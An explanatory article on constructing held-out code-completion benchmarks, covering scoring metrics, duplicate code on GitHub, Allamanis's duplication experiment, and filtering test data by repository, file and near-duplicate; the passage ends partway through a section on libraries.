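# Building Held-Out Code-Completion Benchmarks: Filtering by Repository, File and Near-Duplicate

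## Code completion, its test sets and what "held out" must mean

Code completion means predicting missing code from the code around it. A programmer types part of a line in an editor, a language model proposes the rest, and the programmer accepts the proposal, edits it or keeps typing. To compare models, researchers hide a piece of finished code from a real software project, have each model write a replacement, and score it against the original. A code-completion benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a scoring rule.

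In most benchmarks, anyone can download the hidden code that serves as the correct answer, including the people who collect training data for models. A model trained on that code may reproduce it, and its score then predicts little about how well it will complete new code. Researchers therefore want test sets that are held out, meaning that the test material was not used in training. This is unusually hard with code because programmers often copy files between projects and model developers train on much of the code that is public.

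### Task formats

In next-line completion, the model receives the code above the cursor and writes the next line. This format suits ordinary language models because they learn by predicting text from left to right. But they cannot use the code below the cursor, and a programmer editing an existing file usually has plenty of it. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* by rearranging the training data. They split documents at random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and marked the boundaries with special tokens. A model trained on this format, called fill-in-the-middle, still predicts from left to right, but it processes the prefix and suffix before it predicts the middle. With half the documents rearranged, models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters did as well at ordinary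 left-to-right prediction as models trained without rearrangement.

The right completion often depends on a function defined in another file. A repository is a project's folder of code together with its history, usually hosted on GitHub. In repository-level completion, the model can use the rest of that folder. *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a task by four parts: the code before the gap (X_l), the code after it (X_r), the other files of the repository (R) and the hidden reference (y). The model should assign a high probability to y given the other three. Many repositories are too long for a prompt, so a retrieval program first picks out the passages of R that look relevant.

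In *RepoBench*, Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023) built next-line tasks of this kind by parsing import statements to find lines that use code from elsewhere in the project. In their hardest setting, they hid the first such line in a file, so no earlier call in the same file could serve as a pattern.

### Scoring a completion

Take a small Python function with a gap in its third line:

```python
def average(values):
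    total = sum(values)
    mean = ________
    return round(mean, 2)
```

The programmer wrote `total / len(values)`. A next-line task would stop at the gap, and a fill-in-the-middle task would include the last line as well. If the sum came from a helper function in another file, the task would be a repository-level one. Here are three possible completions and their scores:

| Completion | Exact match | Edit similarity | Unit test |
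|---|---|---|---|
| `total / len(values)` | yes | 1.00 | passes |
| `sum(values) / len(values)` | no | 0.64 | passes |
| `total / len(value)` | no | 0.95 | fails |

Exact match is all or nothing. Edit similarity gives partial credit. It rests on the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, and a common form of it is

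1 − d(ŷ, y) / max(|ŷ|, |y|),

where ŷ is the completion and the bars stand for length in characters. The third completion lacks one letter out of 19, which gives 0.95. The second needs nine edits over 25 characters. A unit test runs the finished function on a known case, here that `average([1, 2, 6])` returns 3. The second completion passes. The third crashes, because no variable called `value` exists. Researchers usually report the share of tasks on which a single completion passes all tests, under the name pass@1.

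In this example, the wrong completion is closer to the reference text than the correct one, and this happens outside toy examples too. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) compared models on completing complex syntax and found DeepSeek V4 Pro's output slightly closer to the reference text than GPT-5.5's, although DeepSeek's pass@1 was 32.4% and GPT-5.5's was 51.4%. Averages partly hide the problem. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 between pass@1 and CodeBLEU, a text-matching score, but the CodeBLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlap considerably.

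Unit tests can mislead too. In *ExecRepoBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored some 1,200 completion tasks from 50 Python repositories by both unit tests and edit similarity. Granite-Coder-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had almost the same pass@1, about 29%, but their average edit similarities were 1.9 and 43.3 out of 100. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence against edit similarity. But on single-line gaps the Granite model passed 58.8% of tasks with a similarity of 0.0, and code that resembles the original so little should not pass so often. Perhaps some of the tests never exercise the masked line, or the two scores came from differently trimmed output.

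Repository-level benchmarks still use text matching mostly for practical reasons. *Green AI* (2026) explains that running tests on RepoBench would require resolving every project's dependencies and building it. Skipping tests is tolerable for short completions because, as Wang and colleagues argue, a single statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a whole function body. *Codev-Bench* (2024) defends edit similarity by arguing that programmers accept roughly correct completions and fix them by hand.

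The choice of score also affects how much leakage can distort the results. Exact match gives full credit to a model that reproduces a memorised file, including the programmer's arbitrary choices such as variable names, but no credit to a model that works out an equivalent line written differently.

### Completion in 2026

Models now also work as agents, which *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) distinguishes from inline completion by their use of tools and their autonomy within live codebases. Older tests of short, self-contained functions leave little room for improvement. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports success rates above 95% on HumanEval, the best known of these tests.

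Completion is still heavily used. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that it accounts for more than 70% of inline editing opportunities in Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Copilot's developers choose between candidate models using unit-tested infilling tasks, language models as judges and finally live experiments on users, because offline scores predict users' behaviour imperfectly. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), from the code editor maker JetBrains, reports that programmers accept about 30% of the completions they are shown.

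Models also still have room to improve on the harder completion tests. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was the best model tested on the 1,800 tasks of Kumarappan and colleagues, with a pass@1 of 43.5%. Fill-in-the-middle now has a second use as training material for agents, in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026).

### Why the same code turns up in many places

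The most visible kind of copy is the fork. GitHub's *About forks* defines it as a new repository that shares code with an original, "upstream" repository. People fork a project to experiment without affecting it or to propose changes, and some forks later develop independently. GitHub displays the parent's name on a fork's page, so forks are comparatively easy to find.

Vendored code, which is third-party code that programmers have copied into their own project's folders, is harder because it looks like any other file there. Generated code comes from a program, such as one that turns an interface description into source files. Two projects that run the same generator can end up with nearly the same file although nobody copied anything. AI assistants may add to this duplication. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on a 2025 crawl of GitHub, notes that such a crawl includes substantial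 amounts of code that models wrote or helped to write.

He, Mockus and colleagues (2026), in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, searched World of Code, a very large archive of open-source history, for file contents that occur in more than one project. They found about 2.2 billion, or 7.4% of all distinct contents. This figure understates copying because it counts each content once, however many projects hold it, and misses copies that differ by even one comment. He and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that more than 70% of active, non-fork repositories share files with others.

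Copying is quick, and it leaves the programmer in control. When the change record gave a reason for copying a vendored library, 70% of the copies were made to work around the upstream project, which a declared dependency would not have allowed. Copies of drivers and other hardware code mostly came from keeping a fork up to date. Only 4.3% of all copies, and 10% of vendored ones, had a documented origin, so a benchmark builder has to find copies by comparing contents. Excluding well-known libraries would not be enough, because at least half of reused files come from small and medium-sized projects, according to *Beyond Dependencies* (2024).

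### The Stack, and training data nobody can inspect

Most of what outsiders know about training data for code comes from The Stack, the main open collection of source code for training models. BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, produced the first two versions, and Hugging Face released the third in 2026.

| Version | Cut-off | Source | Full size | Training subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
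| v1 | 2022 | copies of GitHub repositories | 6.4 TB | about 200 billion tokens |
| v2 | 2023 | Software Heritage, a public archive of source code | 67.5 TB | about 550 billion tokens |
| v3 | 7 August 2025 | direct crawl of GitHub | 113.7 TB | about 4.9 trillion tokens |

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The cut-off is the date after which no data entered the collection. The full third version covers 224 million repositories. (The original paper on *The Stack* describes a smaller first release, 3.1 TB in 30 languages, and writers still quote that figure.)

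If a model was trained on The Stack, as the StarCoder models were, anyone can look up whether a test file was in its training data. But the leading commercial developers do not disclose their training sets. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) names this lack of disclosure as the first obstacle to checking a benchmark for leakage, and Hugging Face makes the same complaint about most code models.

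### The four conditions

A model can complete code correctly because it trained on the answer, because the prompt contained the answer, or because it worked the answer out from the context and a general knowledge of programming. If a benchmark builder rules out the first two, the share of correct completions measures performance on unseen code. If the test projects also resemble the code a reader cares about, the result carries over to that code. Every held-out benchmark relies on this argument, which requires four conditions, any of which can fail on its own.

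1. The test repository is not in the training data, in any version or under any name. *Failure:* the developers trained on last year's snapshot of the project, so the model knows its function names and habits, although the test file itself is new.
2. No copy or near-copy of a test file is in the training data, whichever repository it came from. A near-copy, or near-duplicate, matches except for small edits such as renamed variables or changed comments. *Failure:* a project founded after the training cut-off contains a vendored parser that older projects also hold.
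3. The prompt does not contain the answer. *Failure:* the project keeps a second copy of the test file in its build folder, and the retrieval program pastes the hidden line into the prompt.
4. The test projects represent the use that the score should predict. *Failure:* every test project is a popular Python library, and the reader wants a model for a bank's Java code.

In practice the first two often fail together. Liu and colleagues point out that StarCoder's training data included RepoEval, an early repository-level benchmark drawn from 16 Python projects. The data presumably included the benchmark's files along with its repositories.

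These conditions still need separate remedies. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* removed from its training data every repository that matched a test repository by name or as a known fork. This serves the first condition but misses copies vendored into unrelated projects. Yang and colleagues instead removed test material that shared a run of 20 words with The Stack v2. Their method catches verbatim copies anywhere but can miss a file whose variables have been renamed throughout. Both procedures are forms of decontamination, the removal of overlap between training and test data. Splitting an existing collection in two doesn't help either. Hugging Face's page for *the stack dedup*, a version of The Stack already filtered for near-duplicates, warns that enough of them remain to leak into a custom test set.

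The third condition is meant to exclude prompts that contain a copy of the passage from which the builder cut the answer. Chance matches don't count as leakage, since a line such as `return None` will appear somewhere in most prompts.

As for the fourth, a benchmark can be free of leakage and still not measure what the reader needs to know. In the usage data behind DevBench, Python and JavaScript made up about 55% of completions and C# at most a tenth. Kumarappan and colleagues nevertheless gave each of six languages 300 tasks, because they wanted to diagnose weaknesses in each language, and they say the result is not a proportional sample. Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass@1 of 40.5% overall and 9.9% in C#. The overall figure therefore greatly overstates the model's performance in C# and understates it in Python.

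Anyone with the test set and its prompts can check the third condition. Checking the fourth also requires some knowledge of the intended use. The first two depend on someone else's training data, so for a closed model, outsiders have to rely on dates and on what the model writes when they prompt it with the test code.

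## Duplicate code and how it inflates scores

The second condition for a held-out test is that the training data contain no copy or near-copy of a test file. Definitions of a copy can range from files that match byte for byte to files that share only their behavior when run. The effect on a score also depends on where the copies are. A file that occurs twice in the training data distorts the score much less than one that occurs in both the training data and the test set.

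### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

In software engineering, clones are pieces of code that are identical or closely similar. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) sets out the four types. The table applies them to the `average` function from the previous section.

| Type | What differs | A clone of `average` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spacing, layout or comments | has a comment above the first line |
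| 2 | names or literal values as well | calls the list `prices` instead of `values` |
| 3 | some statements as well | has an extra line that returns 0 for an empty list |
| 4 | the whole text, but not the behaviour | adds up and counts the numbers in a loop |

An exact duplicate is a byte-for-byte copy, which is stricter than Type 1. Near-duplicates cover the rest of Type 1, all of Type 2 and the closer cases of Type 3. A semantic duplicate is a Type 4 clone, which does the same job with different code.

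The border between Type 3 and Type 4 clones is conventional. *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) calls Type 3 clones strong at 70–90% similarity and moderate at 50–70%, and groups everything below 50% with Type 4. The near-duplicate detectors described below require 70–80% similarity, which roughly matches the strong class, although each tool measures similarity differently. Clone researchers also set a minimum size. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) puts it at six lines or 50 tokens, which excludes short idioms.

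Semantic duplicates may give away an answer even though comparing text does not reveal them. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested four open models on functions from their training data. Each model received a function's signature and the code before it, and wrote the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if the two versions agreed on at least 80% of the inputs, their wording differed, and an earlier version of the model, not trained on that data, failed the same test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met these criteria, and functional memorisation was associated with having many semantically similar variants in the training data. These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because Meeus and colleagues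 picked functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules.

### How much code on GitHub is copied

Lopes, Maj and colleagues measured copying across GitHub in *DéjàVu* (2017), reprinted in Máj's thesis *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023). They downloaded about 4.5 million projects, left out forks, and compared 428 million files in three steps. They first used file hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file's contents, to find exact copies. They then used token hashes to find files that matched except for comments, spacing and word order. Among the remaining files, they used the *SourcererCC* clone detector (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) to look for pairs with 80% of their tokens in common.

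| Language | Files | Distinct by file hash | Distinct by token hash | No match at 80% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 million | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Across all four languages, only 85 million files had distinct contents, so about 80% were surplus copies. (The paper's abstract gives 70%, which does not match its counts.) The 7.4% from He and colleagues is much lower because it excludes repeat copies. The last column shows how much an exact filter misses. Of the Java files that remained distinct by token hash, 46% still had a near-copy.

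The figure for JavaScript is so high because some projects include copies of the libraries they use. According to *DéjàVu*, 6% of JavaScript projects had stored their `node_modules` folder, where the package manager npm puts downloaded libraries, and these folders held almost 70% of all JavaScript files. Even without them, JavaScript had the highest duplication rate of the four languages, at 89%. Trivial files explain little of the duplication. The empty file was the most common duplicate, with about 2.2 million copies in Python alone, but the share of duplicates in each language hardly changed when Lopes and colleagues excluded files under 50 tokens.

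They also inspected samples by hand. The most-copied files came from a few well-known libraries and frameworks, and none of the 320 in the sample came from tutorials or Stack Overflow. For near-copies, they checked 20 pairs per language. In Java, Python and JavaScript, code generators had produced most of the pairs. In C and C++, programmers had deliberately copied and adapted 12 of the 20.

Choosing popular projects does not eliminate duplicate code. Among the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, 9% of Java files and 44% of JavaScript files were exact copies.

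These counts compare one snapshot of each project with the others, but training sets increasingly include project histories, which add more copies. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured 306 randomly chosen repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. For 25 mature projects, the figure was 89. An exact filter removes none of these copies, since every saved version differs from the one before by at least a small edit.

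### Copies within one set and copies across the divide

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, classifies duplicates by which set contains the copies. In-train duplicates are copies of a file within the training set, in-test duplicates are copies within the test set, and cross-set duplicates appear in both sets.

The effect of copies within a test set follows from how researchers compute an average. Suppose a set contains |D| files, of which |X| are distinct, and file xᵢ occurs cᵢ times and gets the score f(xᵢ). The measured score is the average over all the files:

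measured score = (1/|D|) Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ).

Now separate the first copy of each file from its cᵢ − 1 surplus copies, and let d be the surplus copies' share of the whole set, (|D| − |X|)/|D|. The sum then splits into two averages:

measured score = (1 − d) × unbiased score + d × duplication bias.

The unbiased score is the average over the distinct files, and the duplication bias is the average over the surplus copies. If d is the fraction of files that are surplus copies, the measured score differs from the unbiased score by d × (duplication bias − unbiased score). This error is zero when the surplus copies are, on average, as hard as the distinct files.

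In a hypothetical test set of ten files, one file occurs four times. A model scores 1 on each of its copies and 0.4 on each of the other six files. The set has seven distinct files, and the other three of the ten are surplus copies, so d is 0.3. The unbiased score is (1 + 6 × 0.4)/7, or 0.486, and the duplication bias is 1. The measured score is 0.7 × 0.486 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.64.

Cross-set duplicates change a file's score, whereas the formula takes the score as given and corrects only for how often the file counts. Suppose the model in the example got its perfect score on the repeated file because it had trained on that file, and would otherwise have scored 0.4 there too. Its performance on unseen code is then 0.4. Removing the three surplus copies lowers the result from 0.64 to 0.486, and removing the last copy as well lowers it to 0.4.

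In practice, cross-set duplicates matter more than those within the test set. Allamanis found that leaving in-test duplicates in place made little difference on average, and explains that their effect is mostly random because a file that occurs twice in a test set may be easy or hard.

In-train duplicates don't inflate a score by themselves, and they can lower it. They give some files extra weight during training, which uses up part of the model's capacity. Most of the models that Allamanis tested did slightly better on new code after training without duplicates. Similarly, *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing repeated passages from web pages containing code raised the average over four code benchmarks and one general test from 37.98 to 41.40. In-train duplicates can still make leakage worse, though.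 Earlier work that Chopra reviews found that models memorise a passage more readily the more often it occurs, so a test file with 50 copies in the training data is a bigger problem than a test file with one.

### The 2018 experiment

Allamanis was the first to measure how duplicates affect the scores of code models. He began with ten public collections of code that other researchers had used for training and testing. To find near-duplicates, he adapted SourcererCC to compare whole files using only their identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and literals (numbers and strings). He left out files with fewer than 20 of these tokens. The adapted tool computes the Jaccard similarity of two files, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number in their union. It counts two files as duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the distinct tokens and above 0.7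 when repeated tokens count separately.

He checked 200 of the pairs that the detector flagged, and all were real duplicates. He did not measure how many duplicates it missed, and it can miss those with renamed identifiers. The `average` function contains eight distinct identifiers and literals. If a programmer renames `values`, the two versions share seven of nine distinct items, a similarity of 0.78. After two more renamings, the similarity falls to 0.45. A few new names matter much less in a long file, but the detector misses a copy with new names throughout, although it is a textbook Type 2 clone. The duplication rates are therefore probably too low.

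The ten collections' creators had already taken steps to remove exact copies, but surplus near-duplicates still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of each collection, with a median of about 20%. Concode had the highest share. It is a collection of single Java functions, which are more likely than whole files to have a near-duplicate.

These shares understate how many test files have a copy in training. If a researcher randomly assigns 60% of files to training, a test file with one copy elsewhere in the collection has a 60% chance of having that copy in training. With three copies elsewhere, the chance that at least one is in training is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In JavaScript-150k, the collection Allamanis used for his completion tests, surplus copies made up 20.7% of the files, but he expected 24.1% of the test files to have a copy in training. Assigning each project entirely to training or testing,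 where possible, usually lowers this share.

He split each collection at random, with 50% of files for training, 10% for tuning and 40% for testing. He trained each model on data that still contained duplicates, as most researchers did at the time, and then scored it on two versions of the test set. One kept the cross-set duplicates, and the other had no duplicates. Since the model was the same both times, the difference in scores comes entirely from the choice of test files.

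| Model and task | With cross-set duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model, next token | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Neural model, identifiers only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| PHOG, values | 77.8% | 71.2% |
| PHOG, identifiers | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| PHOG, string literals | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| JsNice, names of variables | 55.0% | 34.4% |

PHOG is a non-neural statistical model for code completion, and JsNice predicts variable names in obfuscated JavaScript. All figures are accuracies on JavaScript-150k.

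The neural model lost six points of overall accuracy, but its accuracy on identifiers fell by half. Much of a program consists of brackets, keywords and other tokens that any competent model can predict, even without a copy in its training data. Names invented by one programmer are rare, so a model that has already processed the file has a large advantage in predicting them. Duplicates therefore inflate scores that depend on names the most. These should include exact match on whole lines, although Allamanis did not test it.

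The effect of duplication on scores depends on more than the amount of duplication. Java-Large, another of the ten collections, has almost the same share of surplus copies as JavaScript-150k. A model that suggests function names lost 12% of its score in relative terms on Java-Large, while JsNice lost 37% on JavaScript-150k.

All these models are small and older than the current generation. The neural model had a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, vectors of 128 numbers and about three million parameters, and it learned from a single collection. We should not expect the same losses from a model with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. The experiment still shows how leakage works, and its conditions were unusually good because Allamanis controlled both the training and test data.

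### Larger models gain more

Allamanis also varied the size of the neural model's vectors. The gap between the two test scores widened as the vectors grew, both for all tokens and for identifiers alone. He attributes this to memorisation, since a model with more capacity can store more of the duplicated code.

Duplicates can change which of two models looks better. In an invented example, model A scores 0.50 on new code and 0.95 on code it has trained on, while model B scores 0.52 and 0.70. If a share s of the test set has copies in training, A scores 0.50 + 0.45s and B scores 0.52 + 0.18s, so A outscores B once s exceeds 7.4%, even though B is better on new code. With a random split, nine of Allamanis's ten collections would exceed that share. Allamanis did not observe such a reversal, and PHOG remained well ahead of his neural model after he removed the duplicates. But small differences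 between models are common on leaderboards, and a little leakage can reverse them.

Meeus and colleagues found the same tendency in the recent open model OLMo 3, whose 32-billion-parameter version functionally memorised 20–70% more functions than its 7-billion-parameter version.

As an easy check for duplicates, Allamanis suggests running a method that can only memorise, such as one that looks up the most similar training example and copies its answer. If it does suspiciously well compared with the models being evaluated, the test set probably contains duplicates. The check needs access to the training data, so it can't be used for closed models.

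### When duplicates belong in the test set

Allamanis argues that a test set should resemble the code the finished tool will be used on, so duplicates should be removed only if they won't occur in real use. He assumes they won't occur in completion, because a developer who wants a chunk of existing code will paste it rather than type it out.

Deobfuscation is his counterexample. JsNice's developers told him that people often submit code bundled with copies of common libraries, in various versions. The tool needs to recognise these libraries, so it has to train and test on duplicates. Both JsNice figures in the table are therefore useful. The 34.4% applies to users whose code is unfamiliar to the tool, and a figure nearer 55.0% applies to users whose code is full of libraries, if the mix resembles that of the test set.

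Generated code can be left out of the benchmark because nobody types it, so a completion tool rarely has to predict it. The exception is a generated skeleton that a programmer then fills in. Many of the Python near-copies that Lopes and colleagues inspected were files of this kind, start-up files for the web framework Django. Only the handwritten additions to such a file are fair test material.

Configuration files are common and harder to judge. Allamanis found that most near-duplicates in JavaScript-150k were either different versions of one file or configuration-like files that differed mainly in their values. A programmer typically copies such a file and changes the values. If the hidden passage is a value, the near-copies in the training data may not help, and may even lead the model to a wrong answer. If it is part of the shared template, the near-copies contain the answer, but the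 programmer would have copied that text rather than typed it. Deleting the whole file is simple but discards useful test passages along with useless ones. A benchmark builder could instead keep the file and hide only values that no near-copy contains.

The assumption that programmers paste repeated code is weakest for short passages. Programmers type the same loop over a file's lines again and again, and Allamanis presents no usage data to the contrary. Chopra cites earlier work that found code largely redundant in passages of one to seven lines. Allamanis allows for this by counting only whole-file duplication, so a few repeated lines do not make a file a duplicate.

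Filters that look for short matches can flag examples that have not leaked. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which introduces a code-search benchmark for a business programming language, describes an overlap check based on exact matches and runs of 13 words. The check flagged 22.8% of one part of the benchmark, although no pair of question and code occurred in the training data. All 46 questions with an exact match were short, generic titles such as "Copy an array". Deleting them would remove ordinary requests and barely reduce leakage.

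Boilerplate, which falls between the idiom and the copied file, is repetitive code that a programmer cannot easily avoid, such as the lines that open a file, read it and handle errors. In *Data Hound*, Minkov studied boilerplate in The Heap, a collection of code for testing models whose makers removed files that match popular training sets. He searched for boilerplate connected with eight Java programming interfaces. About 21% of the files that use one of these interfaces contained some, but these files make up only 0.3% of the Java files in The Heap.

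StarCoder2-3B predicted 80% of tokens correctly in functions that contained boilerplate, 72% in other functions of the same files, and 68% in a comparison sample without these interfaces. Minkov attributes the advantage to partial memorisation and concludes that boilerplate biases evaluations in the models' favour. The evidence for memorisation is mixed. Given 64 tokens from a function with boilerplate, StarCoder2-3B reproduced the next 16 exactly in 10.8% of cases. Minkov looked up 50 of these successes in The Stack v2, part of the model's training data, and found only 22 in full, though the lookup tool was out of date and may have missed some. When the model had to write a whole function from its signature alone, its exact-match rate was no higher for functions with boilerplate. Much of the 12-point difference may arise because boilerplate is predictable.

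Boilerplate belongs in a completion test even if the model has memorised it. A Java programmer writing code to read a file needs those lines, and saving people from typing them is one of the main uses of completion. By Allamanis's principle, boilerplate should appear in the test about as often as it does in real work. Minkov's results are a good reason to report boilerplate scores separately, since a model that excels at boilerplate may be mediocre at everything else.

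A programmer may want a function that already exists in thousands of repositories, and a model that has memorised it is useful to that programmer. A test of everyday usefulness can therefore include such tasks, but they cannot support a claim that the test is held out, because success on them does not show that the model can complete unseen code. A builder who wants to measure both everyday usefulness and performance on unseen code needs a separate score for each.

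### Weighting copies instead of deleting them

Deleting all but one file from each group of near-duplicates has a cost, because small variations can help a model learn. Allamanis offers an alternative, which is to keep every copy and divide its weight by the size of its group:

unbiased score = (1/|X|) Σ f(x)/c(x),

where the sum runs over all the files, including copies, and c(x) is the number of files in x's group. In the example of ten files, each of the four copies gets a weight of one quarter. The total is 4 × ¼ × 1 + 6 × 0.4, or 3.4, and dividing by seven gives 0.486, just as deletion did.

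Weighting has an advantage over deletion when the copies are only nearly identical. If a model completes three of four variants correctly, weighting gives the group a score of 0.75, while deletion gives it a 1 or a 0, depending on which variant is kept. In training, the same weights stop a popular library from dominating while the model still trains on all its versions. The builder has to find the groups with either method.

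Weighting also cannot correct for leakage. It keeps a duplicated file from counting more than once, but a test file with a copy in the training data still counts once, at its inflated score. In the example, weighting leaves the result at 0.486, while the model scores 0.4 on unseen code. Weighting can therefore replace deletion for in-train and in-test duplicates, but the builder has to remove a cross-set duplicate from the training data or exclude it from the held-out score.

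## Excluding whole repositories

The first condition rules out training on any part of the test repository, since even its other files give a model an advantage. Benchmark builders usually meet it by keeping or excluding each repository as a whole, so they must be able to recognise a repository wherever it appears.

### Splitting by file, project or owner

A researcher who trains a model from scratch can choose whether to split the data by file, project or owner. Splitting by file assigns each file to training or testing at random, so most large projects end up with files in both sets. Splitting by project keeps all files of a repository in the same set, and splitting by owner keeps all repositories of a GitHub account together.

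| Split by | What it keeps apart | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| File | only the file itself | other files of the same project, copies of the file |
| Project | the project's own names, habits and helper functions | forks, vendored code, the owner's other projects |
| Owner | code that a person or company reuses in its own projects | forks, which belong to other accounts, and vendored code |

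Splitting by project instead of by file removes most duplicates between the training and test sets, but some remain because different projects contain near-copies of the same files. For Java-Large, one of the ten collections he examined, Allamanis expected 24.1% of test files to have a near-copy in training under a split by file. The figure was 8.9% under the split by project that the collection's creators had supplied.

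The unit also affects scores. LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, trained a model to describe Java functions in one sentence, using 2.1 million functions from more than 28,000 projects. They scored the descriptions with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. The model averaged 17.41 over four random splits by project and 23.02 over four random splits by function, and every split by function gave a higher score than every split by project. They call the increase false because it comes from training on functions from the test projects. Likely causes include shared vocabulary and overloaded functions, which have the same name but take different parameters.

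This dataset still needed a search for duplicates after it was split by project. *Project-Level Encoding for Neural Source Code Summarization of Subroutines* (2021) reused it with a stricter filter for near-copies and reports that the scores of older models usually fell, although nothing else in the data or settings had changed.

Splitting by owner is stricter than splitting by project and excludes much more data. *OctoPack* (2023) compares The Stack with CommitPack, a collection of code changes from 1.9 million repositories. The Stack contains 49.3% of CommitPack's repositories and 80.3% of its account names. Someone who drew test projects from CommitPack for a model trained on The Stack could therefore use about half of the repositories under a project rule, but only about one account in five under an owner rule. The people behind those remaining accounts may not be typical programmers,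 since they have no other public code. If the builder also searches for near-copies, the owner rule mainly prevents testing on an owner's style and private conventions that the model saw in training. It is most useful when a company's projects all rely on the same internal framework.

### How to recognise a repository

For a model trained on most of GitHub, the benchmark builder has to compare a list of test repositories with a list of training repositories. The simplest way is to match names, which on GitHub consist of an account and a project. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), BigCode obtained licence information by looking up archived repositories by name in a public record of GitHub activity. Name matching can miss a project that its owner has renamed or moved to another account, because the training data may list it under the old name.

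GitHub also gives each repository a numeric ID that stays the same when the repository is renamed. If the dataset records these IDs, matching on them catches renamed repositories, but it misses copies because each copy gets its own ID.

Fork records connect some of these copies. For each fork, GitHub's API reports a "parent", the repository it was forked from, and a "source", the original at the start of the chain. A builder needs the source, since the parent may itself be a fork. Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020) point out in *Forking Without Clicking* that these records cover only forks made with GitHub's own fork function. Linux developers usually copy the kernel with git instead, so GitHub holds several copies of the full Linux history that it does not list as forks. Fork records also miss mirrors, which are copies of a project kept on another host.

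The fourth method compares histories. A commit is a saved version of a project, and git identifies it by a hash computed from its contents and from the commit before it. Two people are extremely unlikely to produce the same commit independently, so two repositories that share one almost certainly share a history, even if their names and hosts differ. But if someone downloads the files and uploads them to a new repository, the new repository won't contain the old commits. Pietri and colleagues offer a looser test for such cases, which counts two repositories as related if their complete folders were identical at some point in their histories. This test misses a re-upload if the uploader changed the files, or added even one, before the first commit.

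A test project may also be in a subfolder of another repository. This can happen in a monorepo, which holds many projects, or when a repository vendors the project's code, usually without its commit history.

| Where the test project turns up | Name | Numeric ID | Fork record | Shared commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under a new name | missed | found | no help | found |
| in a fork made on GitHub | missed | missed | found | found |
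| in a mirror on another host | missed | missed | missed | found |
| in a re-upload without history | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| inside a monorepo | missed | missed | missed | found if its history came along |
| in a vendored folder | missed | missed | missed | found if its history came along |

Grouping repositories by shared commits is the best single method. In *Deforking the World of Code*, Mockus (2026) applied it to nearly all public code, sorting some 269 million repositories into families. He checked the result against 46.1 million forks whose parents were also in his archive, and 99.01% were in the same family as their parent. Of all the families, 5.53% covered more than one host and 1.54% began outside GitHub, so GitHub's fork records could not have revealed them in full.

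The 99.01% measures only how rarely the method misses a declared fork. The method's more serious weakness is that it can group unrelated projects. If A shares a commit with B, and B shares another with C, all three may be grouped into one family even if A and C have nothing in common. Mockus used a clustering algorithm that looks for densely connected groups, but his largest family still contained 443,010 repositories. Many of the false links came from trivial commits, such as an empty first version or a standard licence file. The most widely shared set of commits occurred in 267,200 repositories. Mockus (2020) also notes in *A Complete Set of Related Git Repositories Identified via Community Detection Approaches* that developers can push commits into unrelated repositories.

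When Mockus ignored commits shared by more than 250 repositories, the largest family shrank to 183,654 repositories. Further cuts hardly reduced it, and when he inspected the repositories that linked the family, he found real connections. Qt, a toolkit for graphical programs, includes the history of the Chromium browser, and the Linux distribution Debian includes Qt.

The effect of such false or distant links depends on whether the builder is filtering the test set or the training data. A builder choosing test projects loses one candidate for each wrong link, while a missed link puts a training repository in the test. It therefore makes sense to use the broad families and reject any candidate with a relative in the training data. But a developer removing test repositories from training data could delete 183,654 repositories because one test project contains Chromium. It is then better to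 remove only the closest relatives and check the rest with a search for near-copies.

### Libraries known through their users

A model can learn a good deal about a repository without training on any of its files. For example, thousands of projects that use NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, contain calls such as `np.mean(scores, axis=0, keepdims=True)`. A model trained on these projects learns that the function exists, what its parameters are called and how programmers usually combine them, even if the developers removed every copy of NumPy itself from the training data. If a test then hides a call to `mean` inside NumPy's own code, the model can predict much of the call from what it learned in those projects.

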